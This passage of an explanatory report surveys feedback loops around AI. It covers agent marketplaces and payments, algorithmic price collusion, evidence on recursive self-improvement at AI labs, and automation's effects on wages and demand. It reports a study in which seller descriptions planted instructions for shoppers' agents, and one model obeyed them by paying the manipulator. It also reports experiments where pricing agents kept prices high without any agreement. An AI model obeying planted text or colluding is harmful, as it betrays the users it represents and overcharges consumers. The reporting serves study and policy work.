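*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market where agents represent both customers and businesses. In the larger version, 100 customers sought particular meals or building services from 300 businesses. A customer's agent could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay. It did not know at first which restaurants had, say, outdoor seating, and the restaurants did not know how much the customer was willing to pay.

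The study counted an order as a success only if it included everything the customer wanted, and it valued a successful order at twice the average price. A meal that normally costs $10 was therefore worth $20, so an agent that bought the right one for $9 gained its customer $11. An agent that paid $9 for a meal without the required parking lost its customer the full $9.

Most of the leading models did better than a buyer who knew every price but not which businesses had the right amenities. When the search tool supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. The agents could ask about details that a person might not bother to phone a restaurant about, which made searching easier and helped customers.

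When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it could probably do better than this result. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted far more as the list grew, but its results did not improve.

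All the models also tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better offer. Bansal and colleagues suspect this explains part of the harm from longer lists, since contacting more unsuitable businesses makes a poor early offer more likely. Such biases vary from person to person, but if millions of shoppers used a few models with the same bias, businesses would have good reason to spend money on faster replies rather than better food, much as trading firms pay for speed.

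Businesses can also try to manipulate the agents directly. Bansal and colleagues tested invented awards, fake reviews, false warnings about competitors, and text in a restaurant's description written to look like instructions to the customer's agent. According to Microsoft's own summary of the study, Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these, while GPT-4o sent every payment to the manipulator when the description contained such instructions. Text that works on one copy of an agent will probably work on many others, whereas a dishonest salesperson has to persuade customers one at a time.

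The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may choose better. But sellers' agents will improve too, and they can test thousands of descriptions to find the ones shoppers' agents prefer. Easier search is therefore most likely to benefit shoppers in markets where they can check what they bought and where sellers who lie lose access.

### Letting an agent pay

An agent that can find a product but not pay for it needs a person to complete the purchase. Several companies have published standards that let agents pay. Google developed its Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, with more than 60 organizations, including Mastercard and PayPal. The protocol uses "mandates", which are digitally signed records of what a buyer has authorized. A shopper can sign for a particular basket at a particular price. She can also sign conditions in advance, such as two concert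 tickets for under $200, and the agent can then buy them when they go on sale without her being present.

The same month, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released a rival standard for purchases inside ChatGPT. At first, shoppers confirmed each order, so a person still started the payment.

Company support for these standards is much better documented than their use. Many of the large figures in circulation are forecasts. For example, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites a McKinsey estimate that agents could handle $900 billion to $1 trillion of US consumer retail sales by 2030. That estimate doesn't measure how many purchases agents make today without a person's approval.

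Sellers have gone further, although people often remain involved. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, a large Chinese marketplace for used goods, have adopted generative AI for pricing. Bichler and colleagues describe commercial designs in which agents prepare a price change for an employee to approve. Markets in which agents set prices, choose products and pay for them without human approval still seem to exist mainly in experiments.

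### Collusion without an agreement

Competition law was written for people who make deals with each other. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. European Union law covers agreements and "concerted practices", a broader term that still requires some coordination. Two neighboring gas stations can generally match each other's prices legally if each decides to independently.

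Sellers who agree on prices are still liable when software carries out the agreement. In 2015, US prosecutors charged David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, with agreeing on prices with competitors and writing code to carry out the agreement. He pleaded guilty. It is harder to decide whether competitors break the law by using the same pricing software. In 2024, the Justice Department sued RealPage because its software used confidential data from competing landlords to recommend rents. A settlement proposed in 2025 would restrict RealPage's use of recent confidential data. California has amended its competition law to cover pricing algorithms that competitors share.

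The agents in the experiments by Fish and colleagues shared no data except their posted prices, and their owners had made no agreement. Such a case would be hard to prosecute under the usual American approach. Officials have still warned companies not to rely on ignorance. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the Justice Department, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

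One response would be to require companies to tell their agents not to collude, but experiments have produced mixed results on whether this works. In Keppo and colleagues' tests of GPT-5 mini, the instruction moved prices for two patient sellers from 57 percent above the competitive level to 29 percent below it. In Garra's experiment, a warning reduced prices but did not eliminate the excess. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied sellers that chose quantities rather than prices, and found no reliable benefit from a written ban. Keppo and colleagues add that firms may have little incentive to give such an instruction and that regulators may be unable to verify it.

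Penalties and new competitors had more consistent effects. Garra subtracted the expected damages for overcharging from sellers' profits, which brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding another seller that priced at random lowered prices further. When Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used an outside system that checked market results for signs of collusion and imposed published penalties, severe collusion fell from 50 percent of runs to 5.6 percent. In a simulation, though, the experimenter knows the competitive price, which a court would have to estimate from incomplete data on costs and demand.

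Lawmakers who banned collusion without an agreement would also have to decide which sellers to hold responsible. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini did most to keep prices high, but the sellers that priced just below it made more money. Penalizing whoever raised the price first would therefore punish the seller that gained less. Lawmakers could reach those that undercut it by basing penalties on profits, but that might also punish a firm that had lower costs.

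Unlike investigators of human cartels, regulators could restart an agent with its original records, change a rival's price, and see how it responds, much as Fish and colleagues did with the agents' notes. The results from Bichler and colleagues suggest that the test would have to reproduce the whole setup, including the price history the agent sees and how often it sets a price, because the same model may compete in one setup and keep prices high in another.

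## Does AI that improves AI accelerate itself?

When AI systems help with AI research, the loop produces a better AI system, which can then help with the next round. A pricing agent, by contrast, changes prices but remains the same agent. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task would design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Many people now call this process recursive self-improvement, although some apply the term to any AI help with AI research and others only to full automation.

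The loop accelerates itself only if better AI speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty of new discoveries slows it down.

### Research before AI joined in

Discoveries have always made later discoveries easier or harder. A better microscope helps biologists find things they could not see before, but once researchers in a field have found the obvious things, they have to work harder to find more. In 1995, the American economist Charles Jones combined both effects in one number, the elasticity of new discoveries with respect to existing technology, with the number of researchers held constant.

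Growth speeds up by itself only if the elasticity is above one. Suppose a fixed group of researchers raises a technology's performance from 100 to 110 in a year, which is 10 percent growth. If the elasticity is 0.5, they add 20 a year by the time performance reaches 400, and growth has fallen to 5 percent. If it is 1.2, they add about 53 a year at that point, and growth has risen to 13 percent.

Jones, Nicholas Bloom and two other economists found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that it is usually well below one. Continuing to double computer chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. According to Cunningham and colleagues, studies of software and AI algorithms also find that past discoveries alone do not produce self-sustaining acceleration.

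### Adding AI to the loop

Cunningham and colleagues extend Jones's model to AI research. They measure technology by algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing power developers need to train a model of a given ability. By one measure, the computing power needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years.

More efficient algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find still better algorithms. This new loop works alongside the older one, in which existing algorithms help or hinder later discoveries directly. To combine them, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along each loop and add the results. With researchers and computing power held constant, algorithmic efficiency accelerates by itself if

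D + M × H > 1

D is the direct effect of existing algorithms on new discoveries, as in Jones's model. M is how strongly better algorithms improve AI models, and H is how strongly better models speed up discovery. Suppose D is 0.4, M is 0.5 and H is 0.8. Then D + M × H is 0.8, so the growth rate falls by about 13 percent each time efficiency doubles. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and H rises to 1.4, the sum is 1.1 and the growth rate rises by about 7 percent with each doubling.

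Good's conclusion does not necessarily follow from this model. Even if AI could do all the research as well and as cheaply as people, the sum could stay below one because new ideas had become too hard to find. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities becoming infinite in a finite time, which is a much stronger claim than acceleration.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

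To estimate the loop's strength, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three quantities, multiply them, and again compare the result with one.

The return to research is growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in research effort. One estimate is that efficiency triples every year. Staff and computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. At that value, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep efficiency growing at the same rate.

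The next quantity is how much a model's capability improves when its algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. Past models trained with twice the computing power scored about 4.5 points higher, or 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training computing power. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling computing power.

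Nobody has a good measurement of the remaining quantity, which is how much one more ECI point adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore calculate the value at which the product reaches one, which is 1 / (1 × 6.5), or about 15 percent more research effort per point. At this threshold, a doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, which double research effort, just enough to keep up the pace. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet the threshold, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

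The actual figure seems to have been lower. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, in a survey the company published with another model, Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, compounded. Staff would have needed to become nearly 12 times as productive to reach the threshold.

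At 9 percent per point, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by only about 48 percent. Progress would then slow unless Anthropic also added researchers or chips.

### How much the estimate depends on its inputs

The threshold depends on the assumed speed of algorithmic progress, and published estimates of that speed differ widely. The table shows the threshold recalculated for four estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, assuming in each case that research effort triples every year.

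| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

If the highest estimate is right, a gain of 9 percent a point is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort may be growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If each year total effort now grows fivefold while efficiency only triples, the threshold rises to about 23 percent.

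The fourfold gain is the weakest input, because it relies on people's judgments of their own productivity. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that its small sample, framing and coarse questions made the answers poor evidence about risk. Counting output can also mislead. Anthropic reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

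Research also needs computing power, so even an accurate figure for staff productivity would overstate the growth of research effort. If productivity actually doubled, the figure per point falls from 9 percent to about 4 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate research effort from spending. They treat a one-point gain in ECI as equivalent to having roughly 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers, then multiply that percentage by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. A company would therefore have to spend at least half its research budget on running them to reach the 15 percent threshold. The share is probably still low, but companies do not publish it, and the 15 to 30 percent range comes from 2023 estimates.

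Despite these uncertainties, Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is strengthening. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised researchers' productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over two years probably understates how much one more point helps now. They also cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, in which Claude models from 2025 beat human researchers 50 percent of the time and Mythos Preview beat them 64 percent in April 2026.

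### Fast progress on part of the problem

AI will probably help with some parts of research much more than others, which can produce a burst of progress that soon fades. Suppose training a model takes two steps that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI keeps halving the amount one step uses but cannot improve the other. The total falls from 100 units to 75, then 62.5, 56.25 and about 53. It can never fall below 50, so efficiency can at most double.

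Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. The loop may meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration at first, but each further gain on the easy step matters less. A spurt can also end because a process nears its limit. If a program already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its efficiency. The largest gains should come where AI can check its own work with little time and computing power, as when it tries to make a program run faster. Testing a new design for a large model takes much more of both.

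Faster AI research could also have a limited effect on the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The research loop needs only the narrow ones to improve. AI could therefore become very good at programming and mathematics while progress stayed slow in work where success is harder to judge. Fast narrow progress might still eventually help with that other work, for example if AI found an algorithm that let models learn from far fewer examples.

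### Does computing power limit the loop?

AI systems that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to run themselves. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and other work outside the final training of its models.

Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments a week and its staff can design that many. If AI designs 1,000 a week, the company can still run only 100. The extra designs help because the company can pick the most promising ones, but how much they help depends on how well good judgment can replace experiments.

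Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether researchers can replace computing power in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), using data on four leading AI companies. In one version of the analysis, researchers and computing power could largely replace each other, which would let the loop continue with a fixed number of chips. In the other version, which accounted for the growing amount of computing power that experiments need as leading models get larger, they could not. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

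There is a similar dispute about training. A study led by Hans Gundlach found that algorithmic progress has helped large models much more than small ones. If better algorithms help only when a company also trains larger models, an AI that invented them quickly would soon have to wait for more chips. But companies may have developed algorithms that suit large models because they expected to build them. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for different algorithms.

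Companies can also buy more chips as their revenue grows, but building data centers takes much longer than changing software. A shortage of good training data could slow the loop too, although AI may be able to help produce some of that data.

### What delay does to the loop

The basic model from Cunningham and colleagues leaves out the time it takes to turn a discovery into a better AI system. An AI system might find an improvement in an afternoon, but the improvement can't help researchers until the company has trained, tested and installed the next version.

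Burtsev includes this delay and also allows for improvements that never reach the next model. The gain, R, is

R = c × a / s

Here a is how much a small step in capability would raise research productivity if every useful result got through, c is the fraction that gets through, and s is how much harder the step makes further progress. Suppose a is 30 percent, c is 50 percent and s is 20 percent. Then R = ca/s = 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.2 = 0.75, and the effect of each improvement fades. If faster testing raises c to 80 percent, R rises to 1.2 and improvements build on one another, even though the AI itself is no more capable.

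If R is 1.5 and improvements take six months to feed back, their effect can grow by at most 50% every six months. Doubling therefore takes at least ten months, however many researchers the company employs. Cutting the delay to three months would halve the minimum doubling time but leave R unchanged.

Burtsev simulated loops of different strengths, with a six-month delay. The table shows how long each took to reach an assumed level of general human ability, and then a much higher level.

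| Highest value of R | Years to human level | Further years to the higher level |
|---|---|---|
| No AI feedback | 24 | 72 |
| 0.2 | 21 | 53 |
| 1.1 | 13 | 12 |
| 2.1 | 8 | 3 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Burtsev chose the 24-year starting point to match expert surveys and has no direct measurements of the loop's strength, so the simulations are not forecasts. They show that a loop can save decades even when R never exceeds one. In every case, R eventually falls below one because discoveries become harder near the limit of what current methods can achieve. A scientific breakthrough could raise that limit and start another period of acceleration.

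Companies can also amplify one another's progress. Suppose an improvement worth 10 at either of two companies leads to another worth 7 at the same company and one worth 4 at its rival. Within one company alone, each improvement would be smaller than the last. Across both companies, each improvement worth 10 leads to improvements worth 11 in total, so progress builds up. Measurements at only one company could therefore miss a loop that runs through published papers, shared software and employees who change jobs.

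### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's benchmark results, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since then as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the cause and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. On these estimates, Anthropic would have improved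 its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

This result is good evidence that AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic, but much weaker evidence that the acceleration sustains itself. Showing that would require the pace to keep rising while the number of researchers and chips stayed constant. Training computing power did not have to grow faster to produce the result, but it may still have been growing. A temporary growth spurt could also double the pace for a year.

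The size of the acceleration is uncertain too. Lorica reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that progress may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make any later increase look larger. Chan and Huamani point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to check, so the acceleration may not extend to messier work.

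Much of the evidence for acceleration comes from models that Anthropic has not released. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's findings, argues that public models alone could fit a steady pace of progress with a single jump at Mythos. An earlier Anthropic estimate of the acceleration, which did not include the newest internal models, was 1.7 times.

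In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported a much larger effect, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. If they were accurate, something else, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, would have to explain why the company's models improved only about twice as fast. The newer models also have higher ECI scores than Opus 4.8, so a twelvefold gain would not show that the loop had reached the threshold of 15 percent per point.

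Employees told METR that progress came mainly from researchers working with AI assistance rather than from fully autonomous AI. METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. It saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion and changed its view of possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

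Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to verify.

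The report appeared two weeks before Anthropic's shares were due to begin trading. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, connects talk of an intelligence explosion with the AI investment boom and says METR has close ties to the industry. Chan and Huamani report that METR takes donations but no payment from AI companies, although the companies let it use their models for free. Anthropic's financial interest in the result is a good reason to want the missing evidence, but it does not show that METR's estimate is wrong.

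The findings also matter for Anthropic's safety rules. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold its policy calls "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

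### What OpenAI and Google report

OpenAI has an internal index of self-improvement that measures how well its models perform AI research tasks, including finding faults in research systems, improving training methods and running experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7 percent, according to Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026). OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks or how it weights them, so a score of 57.9 percent does not mean that a model can do 57.9 percent of the work. The index also covers only one part of the feedback loop, which is how well a model can help with research.

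In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can complete, under human direction, well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities, and they had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

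Later claims are harder to assess, partly because they come from a weak source, the newsletter therandomarchivist. Its *2027* reports that OpenAI rated a newer Astra model "High" for self-improvement in November. It also reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already speeding up training. Neither Brin's nor Pichai's statement came with a measurement of the loop.

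### The dispute over an intelligence explosion

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". In the same essay he called on AI companies to slow down, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had estimated in May a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. According to thezvi, extending current trends would put fully automated self-improvement less than a year away.

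Ramez Naam found that agents do much worse on real research tasks than benchmarks suggest, which is a reason to doubt such extrapolations. METR's estimate for Anthropic also relies on benchmarks, so it could overstate how much easier real research has become. But Amodei and Naam could both be right, because research can speed up when agents complete many short tasks for a person who chooses the direction, even if the agents cannot manage a long project alone.

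Forecasters had expected less acceleration than METR found. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi. In a METR study from August 2025, a typical AI expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029, and a typical forecaster with a strong record gave an 8 percent chance. Effective computing power combines algorithmic efficiency with the computing power that companies use for training. The doubling at Anthropic concerns benchmark scores at one company, so it does not settle those forecasts.

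Experiments have come closer to testing the loop directly. Huxiu describes AIDE², an automated research system that ran unsupervised for eight days and produced seven successively better versions of itself. The later versions also did better on tasks they had not seen, but the experiment did not show that they were better at producing further improvements. Evidence of that would matter most for an intelligence explosion, because a system can keep improving itself at a steady or falling rate. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys such work and finds that some systems have improved their own methods of improvement in limited settings. None has yet shown reliably accelerating self-improvement.

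Companies could provide better evidence by measuring how much each new model speeds up development of the next one when staff and computing power stay the same. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that no company has disclosed a system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The companies also do not systematically publish how much computing power they give to AI-directed experiments, or how much of each model's improvement comes from AI's ideas. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a direct test in which a company randomly assigns its research teams different amounts of labor and computing power, possibly using AI workers to reduce the cost. The results could show whether a shortage of chips will limit the loop as AI takes over more of the research.

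## Can production, income and investment sustain each other with less human work?

AI research needs chips, which companies buy with money from sales or investors. Those sales are part of a much older loop, in which firms pay wages, workers spend them, and the spending gives firms a reason to keep producing and invest in new equipment.

AI can change this loop in two places. It can do work that only people could do before, so the economy can supply more. It can also replace workers whose wages paid for much of what firms sell, which may lower demand.

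### Why reinvestment normally fades

Economists often describe supply with a formula such as

Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Here Y is output, L is labor and K is capital, which includes machines, buildings and software. With the same number of workers, 10 percent more capital raises output by only about 3 percent, because the workers can make limited use of extra equipment.

Suppose an economy has capital worth 200 and produces 100 a year. It invests 30 percent of its output, and 5 percent of its capital wears out each year. In the first year it invests 30 and loses 10, so capital grows by 10 percent and output by about 3 percent. The next year it has 10 percent more capital to maintain but only 3 percent more to invest. After ten years output is 125 and growing by 1.6 percent a year. Output cannot pass 173, because at that point replacing worn-out capital takes everything the economy invests.

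Suppose machines can do all the work, so that output is half the capital stock, or Y = 0.5K. The economy again starts with capital of 200 and output of 100, invests 30 and loses 10. But capital and output now both grow by 10 percent every year, and output reaches 259 after ten years. In the terms that Cunningham and colleagues use for AI research, the elasticity of new investment with respect to capital has risen from one-third to one, the value at which the growth rate stays constant.

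Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, add steady technological progress to an economy of this kind. If machines become 2 percent more productive each year, output grows by that 2 percent plus what reinvestment adds. At first, reinvestment adds the same 10 percent as before, for a total of 12 percent. After about 35 years, machines are twice as productive, output grows 27 percent a year, and the growth rate is still rising. If machines also do all the research, output in the model becomes infinite within a finite time, which is impossible in a real economy.

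Partial automation has a milder effect. In a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira, which Aghion and colleagues build on, long-run growth in output per worker is g / (1 − a), where g is the rate of technological progress and a is the share of tasks that machines do. This formula again has the form of the spending multiplier, with a as the gain. If g is 1 percent, growth is 1.5 percent when machines do a third of tasks, 2 percent when they do half, and 10 percent when they do nine-tenths.

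This version does not fit history well. Machines have been taking over tasks for two hundred years, yet US growth rates were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. People may have invented new tasks as quickly as they automated old ones, or the tasks that machines could not do may have held back the rest of the economy.

### How output pays for more AI

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine reinvestment with the research loop in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, AI does some of the work in every industry and in research on software, chips and all other technology. Higher output pays for more computing power, which runs more AI workers that produce both goods and better technology. Growth becomes explosive, meaning its rate keeps rising, if every dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

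In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that growth becomes explosive once AI does 13 percent of the tasks in every sector. At 8 percent, the long-run growth rate would double. Automating a task in chip research moves the economy about ten times as far toward explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because chip research has suffered less from diminishing returns.

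These figures depend heavily on the column's stated assumption that plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work, so that tasks only people can do never hold up the rest. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important in reality, but find that automating further tasks fast enough could overcome them. Even without bottlenecks, an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to reach extreme growth. Their most dramatic simulation, in which output becomes infinite within six years, assumes that AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work elsewhere. Anton Korinek, one of the four, did this research at the University of Virginia and has since joined the Anthropic Institute.

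Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three ways output can feed back into AI. It can pay for computing power to train new models, run research experiments, and run the AI systems that do research. A growing economy also generates more training data.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI that is 1 percent more capable raises output by 0.4 percent, that the extra output buys a proportional increase in computing power and data, and that 1 percent more of both makes AI 0.5 percent more capable. This loop has a gain of 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, which is below one, so it would fade on its own. But its gain adds to that of the research loop, and the total could exceed one even if neither loop's gain does alone. The full calculation needs five elasticities that the calculation for the research loop alone does not. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economy-wide loop to be slower than the research loop.

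### The loop inside AI companies

The same reasoning applies to a single company if revenue takes the place of national output. A better model attracts customers, and their payments buy computing power for the next model. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that this is already happening.

Revenue has grown. OpenAI's annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief. Press reports put it above $40 billion in August 2026. In late September, Axios reported that it was near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Reuters, citing a source, reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

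The world's stock of AI computing power has also grown, doubling every seven months since 2022, according to Davidson and colleagues, who cite Epoch AI. After the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion that year on data centers and other long-lived assets, 77 percent more than in 2025. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans.

Even if the highest revenue reports are right, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $135 billion a year, less than a fifth of what those four companies planned to invest. The comparison is rough, because the four have many other customers and a data center lasts for years. But AI companies must also pay staff and running costs from their revenue, so sales alone could not finance expansion at this speed.

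Outside investors supply much of the difference. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Investors pay such prices because they expect much larger profits later.

The loop therefore still depends on human expectations, which can amplify both increases and decreases in investment. A dollar of new revenue can lead to more than a dollar of spending on chips if investors respond by adding their own money. If investors lost confidence, spending on chips could fall even while models were still improving and revenue was still rising.

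### What happens to wages on the way

Faster growth would not necessarily raise wages. Wages depend on whether automation reduces the number of tasks left for people faster than investment makes those tasks more valuable.

Zeira's model gives a feel for the race. Suppose a machine and a worker are equally good at any task that machines can do. If machines do a share a of all tasks and there are k machines per worker, the wage is

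((1 − a) × k / a)^a

The table sets the wage at 100 for an economy with eight machines per worker and a third of tasks automated.

| Share of tasks done by machines | Wage with 8 machines per worker | Wage with 80 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 100 | 215 |
| One-half | 112 | 355 |
| 80 percent | 69 | 436 |

With eight machines per worker, automation raises wages at first, because the economy produces more and still needs people for half its tasks. Wages fall later, when too many workers compete for too few tasks. With ten times as many machines, 80 percent automation leaves workers better off than ever, because a much larger economy is short of the work that only they can do.

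Falling wages also limit automation in the model, because replacing people then saves less money. With eight machines per worker, firms stop automating at about 89 percent of tasks, because the wage has dropped to 40 and a worker costs no more than a machine. This preserves the remaining jobs, but at the lower wage. If machines could do every task, and firms kept building them, the wage would fall with the cost of a machine.

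Demand for things that only people can provide would help workers. As automated goods become cheaper, people may spend the savings on care, teaching or live music rather than on more of the same goods. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines end up doing nearly every task, yet workers still receive about two-thirds of all income.

### Could layoffs feed on themselves?

These growth models assume that firms can sell everything they make and that savings always turn into investment. In the fully automated example, owners invest 30 percent of output and consume the other 70 percent, so their spending buys all of it without any wages. The models leave out the danger that a real economy might have trouble reaching that point if wages disappeared faster than other spending grew.

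Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (February 2026) describes how that could happen. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and share prices are 38 percent below their peak. Citrini, an investment research firm, calls the piece "a scenario, not a prediction".

In the scenario, companies replace office workers with AI and their profits rise. The workers find worse jobs or none. A product manager who earned $180,000 drives for Uber and makes $45,000, and newcomers like her push down the pay of existing drivers. People who still have jobs save more in case they lose them too. Companies that sell to consumers lose revenue and respond by cutting more staff and buying more AI. Layoffs also reduce some companies' revenue directly. The software company ServiceNow charges for each employee who uses its product, so when its customers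 cut 15 percent of their staff, they cancel 15 percent of their licenses. ServiceNow then lays off its own workers and spends the savings on AI.

Citrini Research calls this cycle of layoffs and lost sales a negative feedback loop "with no natural brake". "Negative" here means harmful. In technical terms the loop is positive feedback, because each round of layoffs reinforces the next. Having no brake means that every 100 layoffs lead to at least 100 more through lost sales, which is a gain of at least one.

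A company that replaces an employee with AI keeps all the savings but bears almost none of the resulting loss in sales, because the employee bought mostly from other companies. Each company can therefore gain by automating even if all of them lose when they do it together. Economists call the loss imposed on other companies an externality. In a 2026 paper, "The AI Layoff Trap", Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas modeled this externality and found that stronger competition makes it worse, because each company then bears a smaller share of the lost demand. In their model, a basic income supports workers but does not change companies' incentive to automate, while a tax on automation does.

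An older model, "Robots Are Us" (2015), by Seth Benzell and three other economists, reaches a similar result through saving. Young workers save part of their wages, and those savings pay for the next generation's capital. When machines push wages down, the young save less, so the economy can end up with less capital and lower output than it had before the machines improved.

The link from weak sales to more automation also has some support. Companies usually invest less in a recession, but Citrini Research argues that the companies in its scenario buy AI instead of labor, so their AI budgets can grow while their total spending shrinks. The economists Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn found related evidence in job advertisements after the 2008 financial crisis. Employers in the US cities that the recession hit hardest raised their skill requirements more than employers elsewhere, and kept them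 high for years. Hershbein and Kahn interpreted this as a sign that the recession had sped up the replacement of routine work.

### Who else could buy what firms produce?

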